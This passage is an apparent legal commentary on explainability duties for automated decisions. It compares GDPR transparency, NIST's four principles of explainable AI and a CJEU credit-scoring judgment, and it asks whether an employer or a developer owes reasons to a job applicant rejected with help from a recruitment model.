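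"Transparent" has yet another meaning in the GDPR, which requires information to be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible". Publishing a file that the recipient can't understand would not be transparent in this sense, though it might meet the testing report's definition.

NIST's separate report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is closer to the CJEU's reasoning. The first principle requires a system to provide evidence or reasons for its outputs, which doesn't by itself make those reasons correct or intelligible. The second requires explanations that the intended audience can understand. The third, explanation accuracy, requires an explanation to correctly reflect how the system produced the output. NIST distinguishes this from the accuracy of the decision, since a system can explain a wrong decision accurately. Under the fourth, knowledge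 limits, a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it has enough confidence in its output.

Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting arguably met the first principle. It failed the second because CK could not understand from it how the company had reached the score, and the conflict between what she was told and the actual profile suggests that it also failed the third. The fourth has no equivalent in the judgment. The nearest legal rule is Article 13, which requires providers to tell deployers about circumstances that could make a system less accurate.

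### Who has to give reasons

A developer can comply with nearly all of these rules and still leave an affected person without reasons for a decision. Suppose a company sells employers a recruitment system based on its own language model. It publishes a safety framework and reports incidents on time. It gives EU regulators the model's documentation, publishes a summary of the training data, labels its chatbot as AI and sends employers a thorough manual. A rejected candidate who asks why the system gave her a low score may still be given no reasons.

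A developer that only supplied the software doesn't have to explain the decision to a rejected job applicant. She has to ask the employer, which both controls the use of her data under the GDPR and used the system under Article 86 of the AI Act. If a manager read the score, interviewed her and then rejected her, the GDPR right may not apply, and Article 86 probably can't help her until December 2027. In that case, the employer could lawfully tell her only that it had used AI.

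If the employer rejected her automatically, it would owe her an explanation but might not have one. It knows only what the developer has told it and what it can find out by running the system on altered applications. Since the CJEU does not accept complexity as an excuse, such an employer has a legal reason to ask how well a system's decisions can be explained before buying it, and to prefer a short list of rules where one would work well enough.
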